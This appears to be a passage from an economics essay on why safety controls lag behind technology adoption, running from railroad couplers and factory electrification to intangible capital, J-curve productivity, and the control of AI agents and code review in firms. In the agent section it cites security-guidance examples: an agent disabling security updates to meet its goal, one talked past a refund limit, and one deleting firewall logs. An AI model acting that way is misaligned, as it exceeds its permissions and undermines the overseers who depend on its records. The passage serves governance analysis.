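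Railroads began installing automatic couplers and air brakes after 1888. Aldrich argues that companies wanted the equipment because it raised productivity as well as safety. In 1889–90 the Interstate Commerce Commission, a new federal regulator, published its first accident statistics, which showed how dangerous coupling and braking were. Congress made the equipment compulsory in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, the first federal law aimed mainly at workplace safety. By 1900 the equipment was in wide use.

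Aldrich's figures show how much it helped. The row for other causes below is what remains after subtracting coupling and braking from the total.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls and overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

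Deaths from coupling fell by more than half and deaths from braking by more than a third. But deaths from other causes were higher in 1901 than in 1889, so the total fell by only 14%. American railroads were lightly built and had few signals, which led to collisions and derailments, and better signals cost money without the same gain in output. Deaths among all railroad employees began a steady decline only after 1910, once the liability law had made each death expensive.

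Railroads bore little of the loss in 1888 and still installed the couplers, so safety controls don't always depend on action by whoever bears the loss. A firm may adopt a control early because it also makes the work faster, but a firm that adopts controls for this reason will get only the ones that speed up work.

### Liability or calmer labor markets?

Aldrich credits the fall in injuries between the wars to higher accident costs and the new safety departments, but he also names other causes. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new, and new workers get hurt more. Factory lighting improved. Coal companies moved from underground mines to safer open pits. He regards these changes as largely independent of the compensation laws.

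Turnover clearly mattered. In manufacturing, injuries rose from 14.9 per million hours in 1939 to 18.6 in 1945, when war production brought in many new workers, and fell back to 14.7 by 1950. They rose again in the boom of the 1960s. Compensation laws were in force throughout, so they can't explain those swings. But the wartime rise of about a quarter is much smaller than the steel industry's fall of three-quarters, so turnover alone is unlikely to explain steel. These figures aren't enough to determine how much the laws reduced injuries, because the steel series starts in 1910, when employers' costs were already rising, and the manufacturing series starts in 1926. Neither covers a long period before the change to compare with the years after.

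Small firms provide a better test. They hired from the same labor markets as large firms and could buy much the same machines, but they reduced injuries less. Aldrich attributes this to their insurance premiums, which were essentially the same whatever their accident record, so an accident still cost them almost nothing extra. This is what one would expect if controls follow losses, but the comparison isn't clean, because small firms also couldn't afford safety departments.

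The Department of Labor's history casts doubt on the role of premiums. Many insurers charged safer workplaces less, but premiums were so low that the discount made little difference to any employer. In this account, the insurers' inspectors mattered more, because they visited plants and helped managers remove hazards. If so, injury insurance worked much as fire insurance had, with insurers inspecting workplaces because they paid the claims. The two accounts differ on whether employers responded to the price of accidents or to the inspectors' advice, but in both, little happened until someone with influence over the factory had to pay for injuries.

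Coal mining shows the limits of this explanation. Underground accidents fell only modestly, even though mine owners faced the same kinds of laws as manufacturers. Making a mine safer was expensive, and many companies were small and saw little return from a lower accident rate. Coal's total injury rate fell by about 23% from 1931 to 1939, slightly more than the rate in manufacturing, but open pits account for some of the drop. Explosions were the only underground danger that clearly declined, thanks to methods the federal Bureau of Mines had developed. Even so, six explosions killed 276 men in 1940, and Congress sent federal inspectors into the mines only after that. Making a company pay for accidents seems to help only if preventing them costs it less than letting them happen.

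### Did the redesign make factories safer?

Step 3 of the argument, that controls are part of the redesign, is wrong for most of the safeguards described so far. Owners could insulate wires, cover gears and fit couplers without changing how the work was organized. Safety departments and committees did change the organization, but large firms created them within a few years of the rise in accident costs, without needing a new building first.

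Rebuilding a factory around electric motors did remove some hazards without anyone having to look for them. In a steam-powered plant, belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire spread through the same holes. Owners sometimes enclosed the belts in costly towers to prevent this. Devine explains that group drive made the holes unnecessary, so an owner could keep production in separate fireproof rooms. Insurers responded by lowering fire premiums after owners installed group drive. Many owners also moved the steam plant to the basement or a separate building.

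Early direct-current motors gave off sparks, a serious fire hazard in air full of cotton lint. In 1893 a General Electric salesman proposed motors that did not spark for a new mill in Columbia, South Carolina, and the owners accepted his bid although it was the most expensive one they received. The motors were attractive both because they reduced the risk of fire and because they hung from the ceiling, taking up no floor space.

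Aldrich counts the spread of electric power among the causes of falling injury rates, because it improved lighting and reduced the danger from shafts and belts. Here the redesign lag probably did delay safety gains. Owners who ran the old shafts from one big electric motor kept the belts that could catch a sleeve, and only unit drive removed them completely. Guards could reduce the danger in the meantime, but few owners fitted them before accidents became expensive.

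Unit drive also created a new fire hazard. *Electrical Installations in Hazardous Locations* (Gustafson, 1932) describes how the steam plant had stood apart from rooms full of vapor or dust, whereas unit drive often put motors and their switches inside them. Industry was also using more gasoline and more lacquers that gave off flammable vapor. Sparks from electrical equipment began to cause frequent fires and explosions.

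Fire-code rules from the early 1890s required vapor-tight globes for lamps in rooms with flammable gas, and by 1901 the code barred ordinary switches from dusty rooms. But inspectors had to decide without guidance which rooms counted as hazardous. In 1925 the code gained a separate one-page article on the subject. Codes for particular trades, such as dry cleaning, often had different requirements for the same danger. A committee under Gustafson then surveyed plants and accident reports, and in 1928 the code's sponsor adopted a full set of rules that treated vapors, dusts and fibers separately.

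Insurers had been paying for these fires all along, but bearing the loss was not enough to produce good rules quickly. Part of the difficulty was that suitable equipment didn't exist. Safety rules usually followed the machines that could meet them, but here the committee wrote the rules first. By 1932 manufacturers were selling complete lines of approved motors for hazardous rooms, although suitable lamps and fittings were still in development.

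## Are safety controls part of the intangible capital that firms build slowly?

Safety controls fit the usual description of intangible capital. A firm pays for them now, they last for years, and little of their value appears in its accounts. But the main estimates of intangible capital combine controls with everything else firms spend on reorganizing, so they can't show how long firms take to build controls. The model behind the estimates suggests why a firm might leave controls until last. Controls take up the time of people who could be doing work with more visible results than preventing accidents.

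### Inferring capital that accountants leave out

A shop's accountants record a new server as an asset, but when its managers spend six months rewriting the refund procedure, the accountants record only salaries, even though the shop can use the new procedure for years. Economists have to infer such assets from other evidence, mainly stock prices and the way firms organize work around computers.

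The stock-market method assumes that investors pay for everything that will earn a company money, whether or not it appears in the accounts. Economists compare many companies to estimate how much each extra dollar of recorded buildings, machinery or computers adds to market value. If the accounts were complete and new equipment cost nothing to put to use, each dollar would add about one dollar. *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) found that computers added far more, as much as $11.80 per dollar according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). The standard error was about $4, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20.

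A company with a dollar's worth of computers probably also has several dollars' worth of trained staff, custom software and new procedures. Investors are probably paying for these too, because a computer is hardly worth twelve times its price. But the method works only if investors judge companies correctly. A company that they value highly because it has few competitors would look the same as one with excellent procedures.

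The result also depends on which other assets economists include. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that each dollar of a firm's accumulated research and development was associated with about $2.90 of market value. When they added a rough measure of organizational capital, built from firms' overhead spending, the figure fell to about $2.05.

Another approach is to test whether computers and new ways of organizing work are complements. If they are, firms that have one should tend to have the other, and firms with both should produce more than their separate effects would predict. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found both patterns in data on individual American firms. The practices that went with computers, described in their 1999 working paper, were broader responsibilities for line workers, more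 decentralized decisions and more self-managing teams. Firms that combined computers with these practices also gained more from skilled workers.

None of these practices is a safeguard, and some could make safeguards harder to maintain. If every team can decide how to work, more people can set up an AI agent without telling anyone, and a central register is harder to keep complete. The reorganization that raises the value of a technology could then lengthen the control lag. This is a guess, since the research measured productivity and the demand for skills, not accidents.

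### How hidden capital distorts productivity

While a firm is building intangible capital, official statistics count the hours its workers put in but leave out the capital they produce, so productivity seems to fall. Later, that capital helps produce goods that statisticians do count, and productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) names this pattern after the letter J because the error in measured productivity first dips and then climbs.

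The 2018 version has a compact equation for the error in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

The sum runs over types of capital, such as software and machinery. For each type:

- z is the price of a unit of capital, and λ is what the unit is worth once a firm has installed it and made it work. So λ/z − 1 is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment.
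- zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output.
- g_I is the growth rate of investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

Suppose that software investment makes up 2% of output and that each dollar of it comes with $2 of unmeasured spending. If software investment grows by 15% a year while capital grows by 5%, the official figures understate TFP growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If growth in software investment then slows to 2% while capital growth stays the same, they overstate it by about 0.1 points.

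The error in measured productivity growth disappears when investment and capital grow at the same rate, however much hidden capital there is. Companies have invested steadily in R&D for decades, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected the error for R&D to be small. Controls could be just as hard to detect. A bank that spends the same amount on audits every year might have very good controls, but they would not show up in measured productivity growth.

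The model's best-known result is that TFP was 15.9% above the official measure by the end of 2017, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for hidden capital tied to computer hardware and software. Syverson (2022), in slides for a talk on *The Productivity J-Curve*, puts the 2016 figures at 3.7% for hardware and 12.4% for software. These add up to 16.1%, or 16.6% if compounded, which is consistent with the published total, allowing for the different year. This checks only the arithmetic, because both parts come from the same method and would both be wrong if stock prices were a poor guide to hidden capital.

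The American figure looks unusual next to newer estimates for other countries. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. Correcting for software alone raised American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points above the official figures, and correcting for R&D and organizational capital as well raised it by up to 1.6. The corrections for the other four countries were much smaller.

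Bounfour and colleagues infer that European and Japanese firms use software that American firms spent heavily to develop, but have been reluctant to spend much on reorganizing. If so, firms can use a technology for many years without a productivity dip because they never attempt the redesign. Alternatively, American share prices may have been high for some other reason, such as market power, which the method would wrongly count as hidden capital.

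An early attempt to apply the model to AI calculated how much hidden investment would be needed to explain slower US economic growth, without evidence that firms had made that investment. Growth slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17, a gap worth $107 billion a year in a $19.5 trillion economy. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so each recorded dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to explain the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that plausible for 2017, given the much higher figure for computers, but not for earlier years, when companies invested far less in AI.

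### A redesign with and without controls

An invented example shows where controls fit into this model. A firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year. For one year, 10 of them redesign the firm's processes instead, and measured output falls to 90 units. They then return to production, and with the new processes the firm makes 115 units a year. Measured output per worker falls 10% and then rises 28%. But in the first year the firm also produced the redesign, using labor that would otherwise have made 10 units. Counting the redesign as output, the firm's productivity never fell.

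Now suppose that two of the 10 workers spent the year on controls. They listed the firm's agents, limited what each could do and trained people to review large payments. This cut the yearly chance of a 50-unit loss from 10% to 2%, which saves 4 units a year on average. The controls cost 2 units of lost output, which the firm recovers in half a year. The other eight workers' work cost 8 units and added 15 units a year, so the firm recovers that cost in about half a year too, and the two investments are almost equally good.

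They look very different from the outside. The table compares the firm with an otherwise identical one that skipped the controls and left those two workers in production.

| | With controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the redesign year | 90 | 92 |
| Output in a later year with no accident | 115 | 115 |
| Yearly chance of a 50-unit loss | 2% | 10% |
| Average output in later years, after losses | 114 | 110 |
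| Chance of going ten years without a loss | 82% | 35% |

The twin has a shallower dip and the same recovery. More than a third of firms like it would go ten years without a loss, and their managers could reasonably believe they had saved money. A researcher would also struggle to distinguish the two kinds of firm by their accident records. Detecting the difference with 80% reliability would take a year of observing about 140 firms of each kind.

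The example so far assumes that the firm bears the whole loss. If customers or other outsiders bear four-fifths of it, as injured workers once bore most of the cost of factory accidents, the controls save the firm only 0.8 units a year. They then take 2.5 years to pay for themselves, while the rest of the redesign still takes about half a year. A manager who expects every project to pay off within two years would approve the rest of the redesign and reject the controls, even though the controls are worth as much to society as before.

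The order of the work matters too. In the J-curve model, installing new capital gets more expensive the faster a firm does it, so firms spread the work out. Suppose that this firm can spare only eight workers at a time and that its agents are already running, so the risk exists from the first day. The eight workers need a year for the redesign and three months for the controls. Building the controls first puts them in place a year earlier but delays the redesign's gain of 15 units a year by three months, a loss of 3.75 units.

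That extra year of protection is worth 4 units on average to a firm that bears all its losses, so that firm would narrowly prefer to build the controls first. It is worth only 0.8 units to a firm that bears a fifth of its losses, which would do better to finish the redesign first and run its agents for fifteen months without controls. The second firm's control lag would come from a sensible business decision, so training its managers to understand the risk better would not change it.

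The numbers are invented, and a few changes could reverse the result. If the 50-unit loss were large enough to bankrupt the firm, or if the redesign added 5 units a year instead of 15, even a firm that bore only part of its losses might build the controls first. If the agents did nothing dangerous until the redesign was finished, there would be no reason to hurry the controls.

### Do firms that adopt AI go through a dip?

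The most direct test of the J-curve for AI comes from a working paper for the US Census Bureau by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI. According to the summary in *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), firms often ran into bottlenecks at first because the new tools didn't fit the way they already worked. As they invested in data systems, retraining and redesigned processes, the effect on productivity went from negative to positive.

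The model predicts this sequence, though factories that adopted AI before the recent wave of agents may be a poor guide to firms that give agents office work. The summary doesn't list safeguards among the investments, but some probably came with the redesigned processes, since a factory that lets software adjust its machines has to decide who can overrule it.

Wang and colleagues also found that firms don't have to build all of this knowledge themselves. They used more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers between some 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments. Hiring them from other kinds of companies brought little benefit. If knowledge of controls moves between firms in the same way, a firm could shorten its control lag by hiring people who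 have already built them. But the companies whose workers brought the largest gains were good at experimenting, and the data don't show whether they were also careful.

More recently, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined AI use and profits at 510 large American companies between 2016 and 2025. The researchers had a language model score the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report to the financial regulator, on a scale from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI built deeply into the business). The scores agreed fairly well with other measures of AI use across industries, including a Census Bureau survey. The researchers compared each company's net profit margin with its own margin in other years, allowing for events that affected all companies in the same year.

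Yu and colleagues conclude that companies in the early stages of adoption were 1 to 3% less profitable than companies that had not adopted AI, and that deep adopters were about 6% more profitable. They mean percentage points, since these are differences in profit margins. The table gives the estimates, with an asterisk marking each difference they report as statistically significant.

| Stage of AI use | All companies | Outside technology | Technology |
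|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.1 | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Pilot | −1.7 | −2.7* | +2.7* |
| In production | +2.8 | +2.4 | +4.3 |
| Deeply integrated | +5.7* | +12.6* | +5.0* |

The evidence for the dip is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the curve. The dip is statistically significant only for pilots outside the technology industry, and technology companies show no dip. When Yu and colleagues compared companies with others in the same sector and year, the dip outside technology shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer significant.

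The later gain remained in that comparison, but it rests on only 19 companies outside technology that had reached the deepest stage, and the scoring method could have produced part of it. To score a 5, a company's report also had to describe AI as central to its financial performance, so a company whose AI projects had raised profits was more likely to score a 5 than one that had reorganized just as thoroughly and lost money. Yu and colleagues warn that the results are correlations, and that profitable companies may be better able to afford AI.

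Revenue per employee, the study's closest proxy for productivity, was 4 to 5% lower among companies that were exploring or piloting AI, and deep adopters did no better than companies without AI. The gains may come later, or deep adopters may have raised their margins in ways that don't increase revenue per employee, such as cutting other costs.

The study also gives reasons to doubt that the stock-market method will work well for AI. Technology companies that used AI had market values 13 to 15% higher, relative to the cost of their assets, than technology companies that barely used it. Most of that difference disappeared when Yu and colleagues compared companies in the same sector and year, which suggests that investors were betting on the whole sector. They also mention Allbirds, a sneaker company whose share price rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rename itself NewBird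 AI, even though the announcement can't have created much hidden capital.

Most companies also rent AI. They pay by subscription or by use, and their accountants treat the payments as running costs, so Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and recorded capital spending. The J-curve equation multiplies recorded investment by a factor for hidden investment. If a firm records no AI investment, the equation gives a value of zero for its hidden AI capital, however much the firm has reorganized.

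### When checking holds back output

A shortage of controls may already limit productivity in software development. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviewed 67 sources on AI coding tools, 29 of them peer-reviewed. In data on more than 10,000 developers, as teams used more AI, the number of code changes they accepted rose by 98%, but the time they spent reviewing changes rose by 91%, and their organizations delivered no more software. A 2024 Google report linked a 25% rise in AI use to a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases.

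Farrag blames a lack of precise specifications, or written statements of what the code must do. A clear specification lets a team test an AI tool's code even if the tool writes it differently each time. Without one, a reviewer must work out both what the code does and what it should do. He treats the specification as a form of governance, much like a contract with a supplier whose work the buyer can't fully predict. On this view, verification and governance are complements that must be in place before AI coding tools raise a whole organization's output.

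The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for his solution. The developer data come from many working teams, but the trial of his approach involved three teams over four months, and he presents it as an illustration. One research team chose and coded all the sources, with no independent check. Some findings are also aging. In a 2025 trial he cites, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools after predicting that they would be 24% faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so that slowdown probably no longer holds. The review problem could persist or get worse, because better agents produce more code for people to check.

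If Farrag is right, some controls differ from those in the invented firm because their absence is visible every day. Managers can see code changes waiting for review, and clearing the queue raises output immediately, so they have the same kind of reason to improve review as railroads had to install automatic couplers. But managers can also clear the queue by approving changes after a quick glance, which raises output just as fast and leaves a review step that does very little. Productivity data would look the same in both cases until something went wrong.

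### Where controls are hidden in the estimates

None of these studies measures spending on controls separately. Bounfour and colleagues come closest because they use overhead, which includes most spending on controls along with sales, administration and management. Following earlier research, they treat 30% of overhead as investment, counting 3% of overhead as software and 27% as organizational capital. Their method therefore counts the same increase in organizational capital whether a firm hires ten security engineers or spends the same amount on advertising.

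*Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, uses more detailed data on transactions between Belgian businesses to measure firms' spending on software, R&D, design, training and organizational capital. It finds that this spending earned much higher returns than ordinary inputs. It has no category for controls either.

| Study | How it detects hidden capital | Where spending on controls would be |
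|---|---|---|
| Hitt and colleagues | Market value per dollar of computers | In the extra market value, if investors recognize it |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Market value per dollar of hardware and software | In the extra market value, if investors recognize it |
| Bounfour and colleagues | Market value, with a fixed share of overhead as organizational capital | In overhead, along with sales and administration |
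| Bijnens and colleagues | Spending on five kinds of intangible investment | Spread among the five |
| Yu and colleagues | Profit margins at each stage of AI use | In ordinary costs, which lower the margin |

A more detailed breakdown of costs would solve only part of the problem. Investors value a control for the losses it saves the company, so stock prices leave out any benefit to customers or the public. In the example, the controls prevent 4 units of loss a year, but investors in a firm that bears a fifth of those losses would value the controls at only 0.8 units a year. The stock-market method would therefore undervalue controls most where outsiders would lose the most without them.

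Some safety controls aren't intangible capital. Deciding which refunds need approval is an investment, since the firm can use the rule for years. The salaries of the clerks who approve refunds are a running cost, and the control stops working if the firm stops paying them. A control built into a software subscription requires no extra investment. Spending on controls may therefore be a poor measure of their quality, and a firm that buys well-designed software could have good controls that barely appear in any estimate of its intangible capital.

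Bounfour and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that organizational capital loses 40% of its value each year. Nobody has measured the rate for safety controls. But if controls for agents lose value nearly as fast, because the agents and their tasks keep changing, a firm would have to replace a large part of them every year to maintain the same level of control.

The estimates therefore support the second step of the argument that slow redesign leads to unsafe deployment better than the third. They suggest that American firms, at least, put a great deal of hidden investment into reorganizing around computers, and the data on manufacturers suggest that AI needs some of the same work. The estimates provide no evidence that controls are part of that investment or that firms build them at the same pace. A firm's recovery from the dip doesn't show that its controls are ready either,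 since the invented firm reaches 115 units with or without them.

Transaction records like the Belgian ones could narrow the gap by separating payments to auditors and security companies from payments for other services. They would still miss the controls that a firm's own staff build. Measuring those requires a survey or inspection that covers them directly, for instance by checking whether a firm has a list of its agents and whether anyone has ever tested the off switch.

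## Which controls can be added at once, and which need work to be reorganized?

A firm can give an AI agent its own identity, cap its payments, record its actions and install an off switch within days, because the software's maker can supply most of the parts and one technical team can turn them on. Other controls are effective only if people outside that team change how they work. These include a complete register of agents, alerts that somebody acts on and, hardest of all, human review. Step 3 of the argument, that controls are part of the redesign, is therefore true only of this second group.

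The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a useful yardstick. The agencies describe five categories of risk:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job needs, so an attacker who takes over a tool connected to it can use that access too.
- **Design and configuration:** the firm sets the agent up badly, for instance by checking its permissions once at start-up instead of before each action.
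- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural:** many agents and tools depend on each other, so one agent's mistake becomes another's input.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or person caused an error.

The agencies recommend controls against all five but don't estimate how long each takes to put in place. The number of people who have to agree to a control is a reasonable guide to how long it will take, so the table sorts the controls by that number.

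| Control | Who must agree | Can a supplier provide it by default? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | IT team | Yes | Days, unless older systems accept only shared logins |
| Caps and blocked actions | IT team and the manager of the work | Yes, but the firm picks the limits | Days |
| Record of actions | IT team, and privacy staff if it holds customer data | Yes | Days |
| Off switch | Manager of the work | Yes | Days, if staff can still do the work |
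| Named owner | The owner and senior management | No | Days within one department; redesign across several |
| Incident response | Security, legal, customer service, senior management | Only for faults in its own product | Weeks to adapt an existing plan, longer to practice it |
| Complete register | Every department that sets up agents | Partly | Redesign |
| Access fitted to each job | Whoever runs each system the agent uses | Partly | Redesign |
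| Monitoring that leads to action | The staff who respond, and their managers | Partly | Redesign |
| Undoing what an agent did | Finance, customer service, sometimes outsiders | Rarely | Redesign |
| Human review of a growing volume | Reviewers, and whoever accepts the risk of unreviewed work | Partly | Redesign |

### Controls that a technical team can switch on

The agencies advise developers to build each agent with its own cryptographic keys. If several agents share a login, the records can't show which one acted, and the firm can't cut off one without cutting off all of them. Separate keys solve both problems without changing anyone's job. They don't help with an agent that an employee runs under a personal login, because to the firm's systems the agent looks like the employee.

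Caps are just as quick to add, and they hold even when the agent makes a mistake. A customer may persuade an agent to ignore an instruction never to refund more than $50, but a payment system capped at $50 would still reject the refund. The agencies recommend limits like this, which agents cannot override, along with a list of approved tools.

Recording an agent's actions is mostly a matter of software too, provided the agent can't edit the record. In one of the agencies' invented cases, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because the firm gave it permission to change files almost anywhere. Removing its permission to change logs would have prevented the deletion without requiring anyone to work differently.

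A firm can stop an agent simply by canceling its identity. It can also set the agent to stop when it is uncertain and refer the case to a person, which the agencies recommend as the default. But an off switch is useful only while staff can still do the work by hand.

A firm has to appoint an agent's owner itself, because a supplier can't. It can do this in a day if the agent works inside one department, but appointing an owner is much harder when several agents share a task. The agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after separate agents plan it, look up the information and carry it out, each with its own partial record. An owner who answers for the result needs authority over all three agents, and if they belong to different departments, the firm may have to create a job with that authority.

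### Controls that depend on other departments

A register of agents is technically just a database. The agencies advise checking it regularly against the agents actually running and refusing access to any unregistered agent. Without that refusal, departments have little reason to register their agents. In 1881, property owners listed their electrical installations in applications to New York's fire insurers because they wanted insurance, and control over access could give an IT team similar leverage.

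Using it would cause friction, however. The sales team's homemade agent would stop working on the first day. Unless departments accept the rule and somebody processes applications quickly, employees will turn to shadow AI, meaning AI tools used at work without the firm's approval or knowledge.

To fit an AI agent's access to its job, someone has to state exactly which records the job requires. The agencies mention two assistants whose access is too broad, a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write in any inbox. Many firms have never had to define access in this much detail. They often give an experienced clerk wide access and rely on the clerk's judgment, so there may be no written list of the records a job requires. Once there is one, the people who run each system have to agree to the new limits, and older software may allow only full access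 or none.

Monitoring software can also be installed before a firm has the people to use it. An agent's records are long and repetitive, and the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can watch them. Alert software can flag unusual behavior, but a firm that has just given an agent a new job doesn't yet know what is usual. The firm also needs someone on duty who can judge an alert and has the authority to stop the agent. If the agent works at night, the firm may have to add a night shift.

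Software alone often can't undo an agent's actions. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that a firm can return to one that worked, but restoring an earlier version doesn't bring back money or unsend an email. A firm can make some actions reversible by changing the process, for example by holding each refund for a day before paying it. Customers would then wait longer, so customer service also has to agree.

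Incident response falls between these two kinds of control. The agencies want firms to treat AI security as part of their existing cybersecurity, and a firm with a tested plan for hacked computers can extend it to agents in a few weeks. The firm still has to decide who tells customers about wrong charges and who may restart the agent, and it has to practice the extended plan.

### Why human review scales worst

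The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Setting this up can be quick, because software pauses the agent and a manager assigns a reviewer. It gets harder as the number of actions grows, because every approval takes a person's time, while a cap works the same at any volume.

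Suppose that five reviewers can each check 20 of the agents' code changes a day, or 100 in all. The agents produce 80 changes a day, so the reviewers keep up. Then the agents' output doubles to 160, and later to 320. The table shows what each response would involve, assuming an eight-hour day spent entirely on reviews.

| Response | At 160 changes a day | At 320 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 60 more waiting each day | 220 more waiting each day |
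| Check as many as time allows | 62.5% checked | 31% checked |
| Shorten each check | 15 minutes each, down from 24 | 7.5 minutes each |
| Hire reviewers | 3 more | 11 more |
| Send low-risk changes to automatic tests | At least 60 changes (37.5%) | At least 220 changes (69%) |

Letting the queue grow soon defeats the purpose of faster agents. After 20 working days at 160 changes a day, 1,200 changes would be waiting, which is 12 days' work for the whole team. Hiring preserves the old standard, but the firm has to keep hiring for as long as the agents' output grows. Checking only some of the changes leaves 37.5% of them unchecked, though the firm can see that gap. Shortening each check hides the gap, because every change still has a person's approval on record.

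Only the automatic tests involve redesigning the work. Someone has to define low risk, write tests that catch the likely errors, and take responsibility when a bad change passes them. The reviewers' job also changes, because they now see mostly difficult cases and may need more than 24 minutes for each.

### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that used all of these responses to some extent. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed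 the same.

By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. In the main estimate by He et al., a developer's own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest came from increases that affected all developers at once, and He et al. can't tell how much of that was due to AI.

The company's number of changes grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

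| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mainly by letting more changes bypass human review. Given the first row and the growth in volume, roughly nine times as many changes a month went without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The slowest of the changes that received a written human comment also took longer. Before the surge, one in ten took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

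These findings also count against the worry about missing controls. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. If human reviewers' comments had been preventing many serious errors, cutting their coverage by almost half should have let more errors through. Either the comments were preventing fewer errors than people assumed, or the AI reviewers caught the errors that human reviewers no longer did. AI review also overtook human review within months of the target, so the lag for this control was short.

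The evidence is much weaker on rare, severe failures, which are the main reason many controls exist. Developers usually reverse a change after someone notices a problem, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

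### Code that never reaches a release

Review at that company weakened when output rose. If it had stayed as strict, the extra code would have piled up, and there are signs of such backlogs elsewhere. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

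Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work under a developer's supervision brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. The 30% figure leaves out agents that work alone, since they can't publish releases themselves.

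Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the previous one's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human work. The values that best fit the line-completion data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Developers with these tools wrote 3.28 times as many lines of code, and applying the formula once per stage gives the predictions below.

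| Stage | Measured gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Code changes submitted for review | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59% unless the human work at that stage were redesigned. But the two values were chosen to fit these same five gains, so the model's close match to them is weak evidence for it.

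Nobody timed the people in the chain either. Demirer and colleagues infer a human bottleneck from the pattern, and review is only one of several possible explanations. Developers may publish on a fixed schedule and put more into each release. Some public projects may have a single developer and no reviewer. Customer demand may also be the limit. The number of new apps on Apple's store roughly doubled to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise.

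The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of code changes submitted for review rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level with all three kinds of tool. The company in He and colleagues' study set its target at that stage, and the study didn't cover its releases.

A control that delays work is safer than one that fails. If people hold up releases until they have read the code, the firm loses time but the control still works. The danger is that managers will then see the control as the obstacle.

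### What it takes to send work around reviewers

Meta has built the fullest example of the last response in the table. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which code changes can go live without a person reading them. Changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use.

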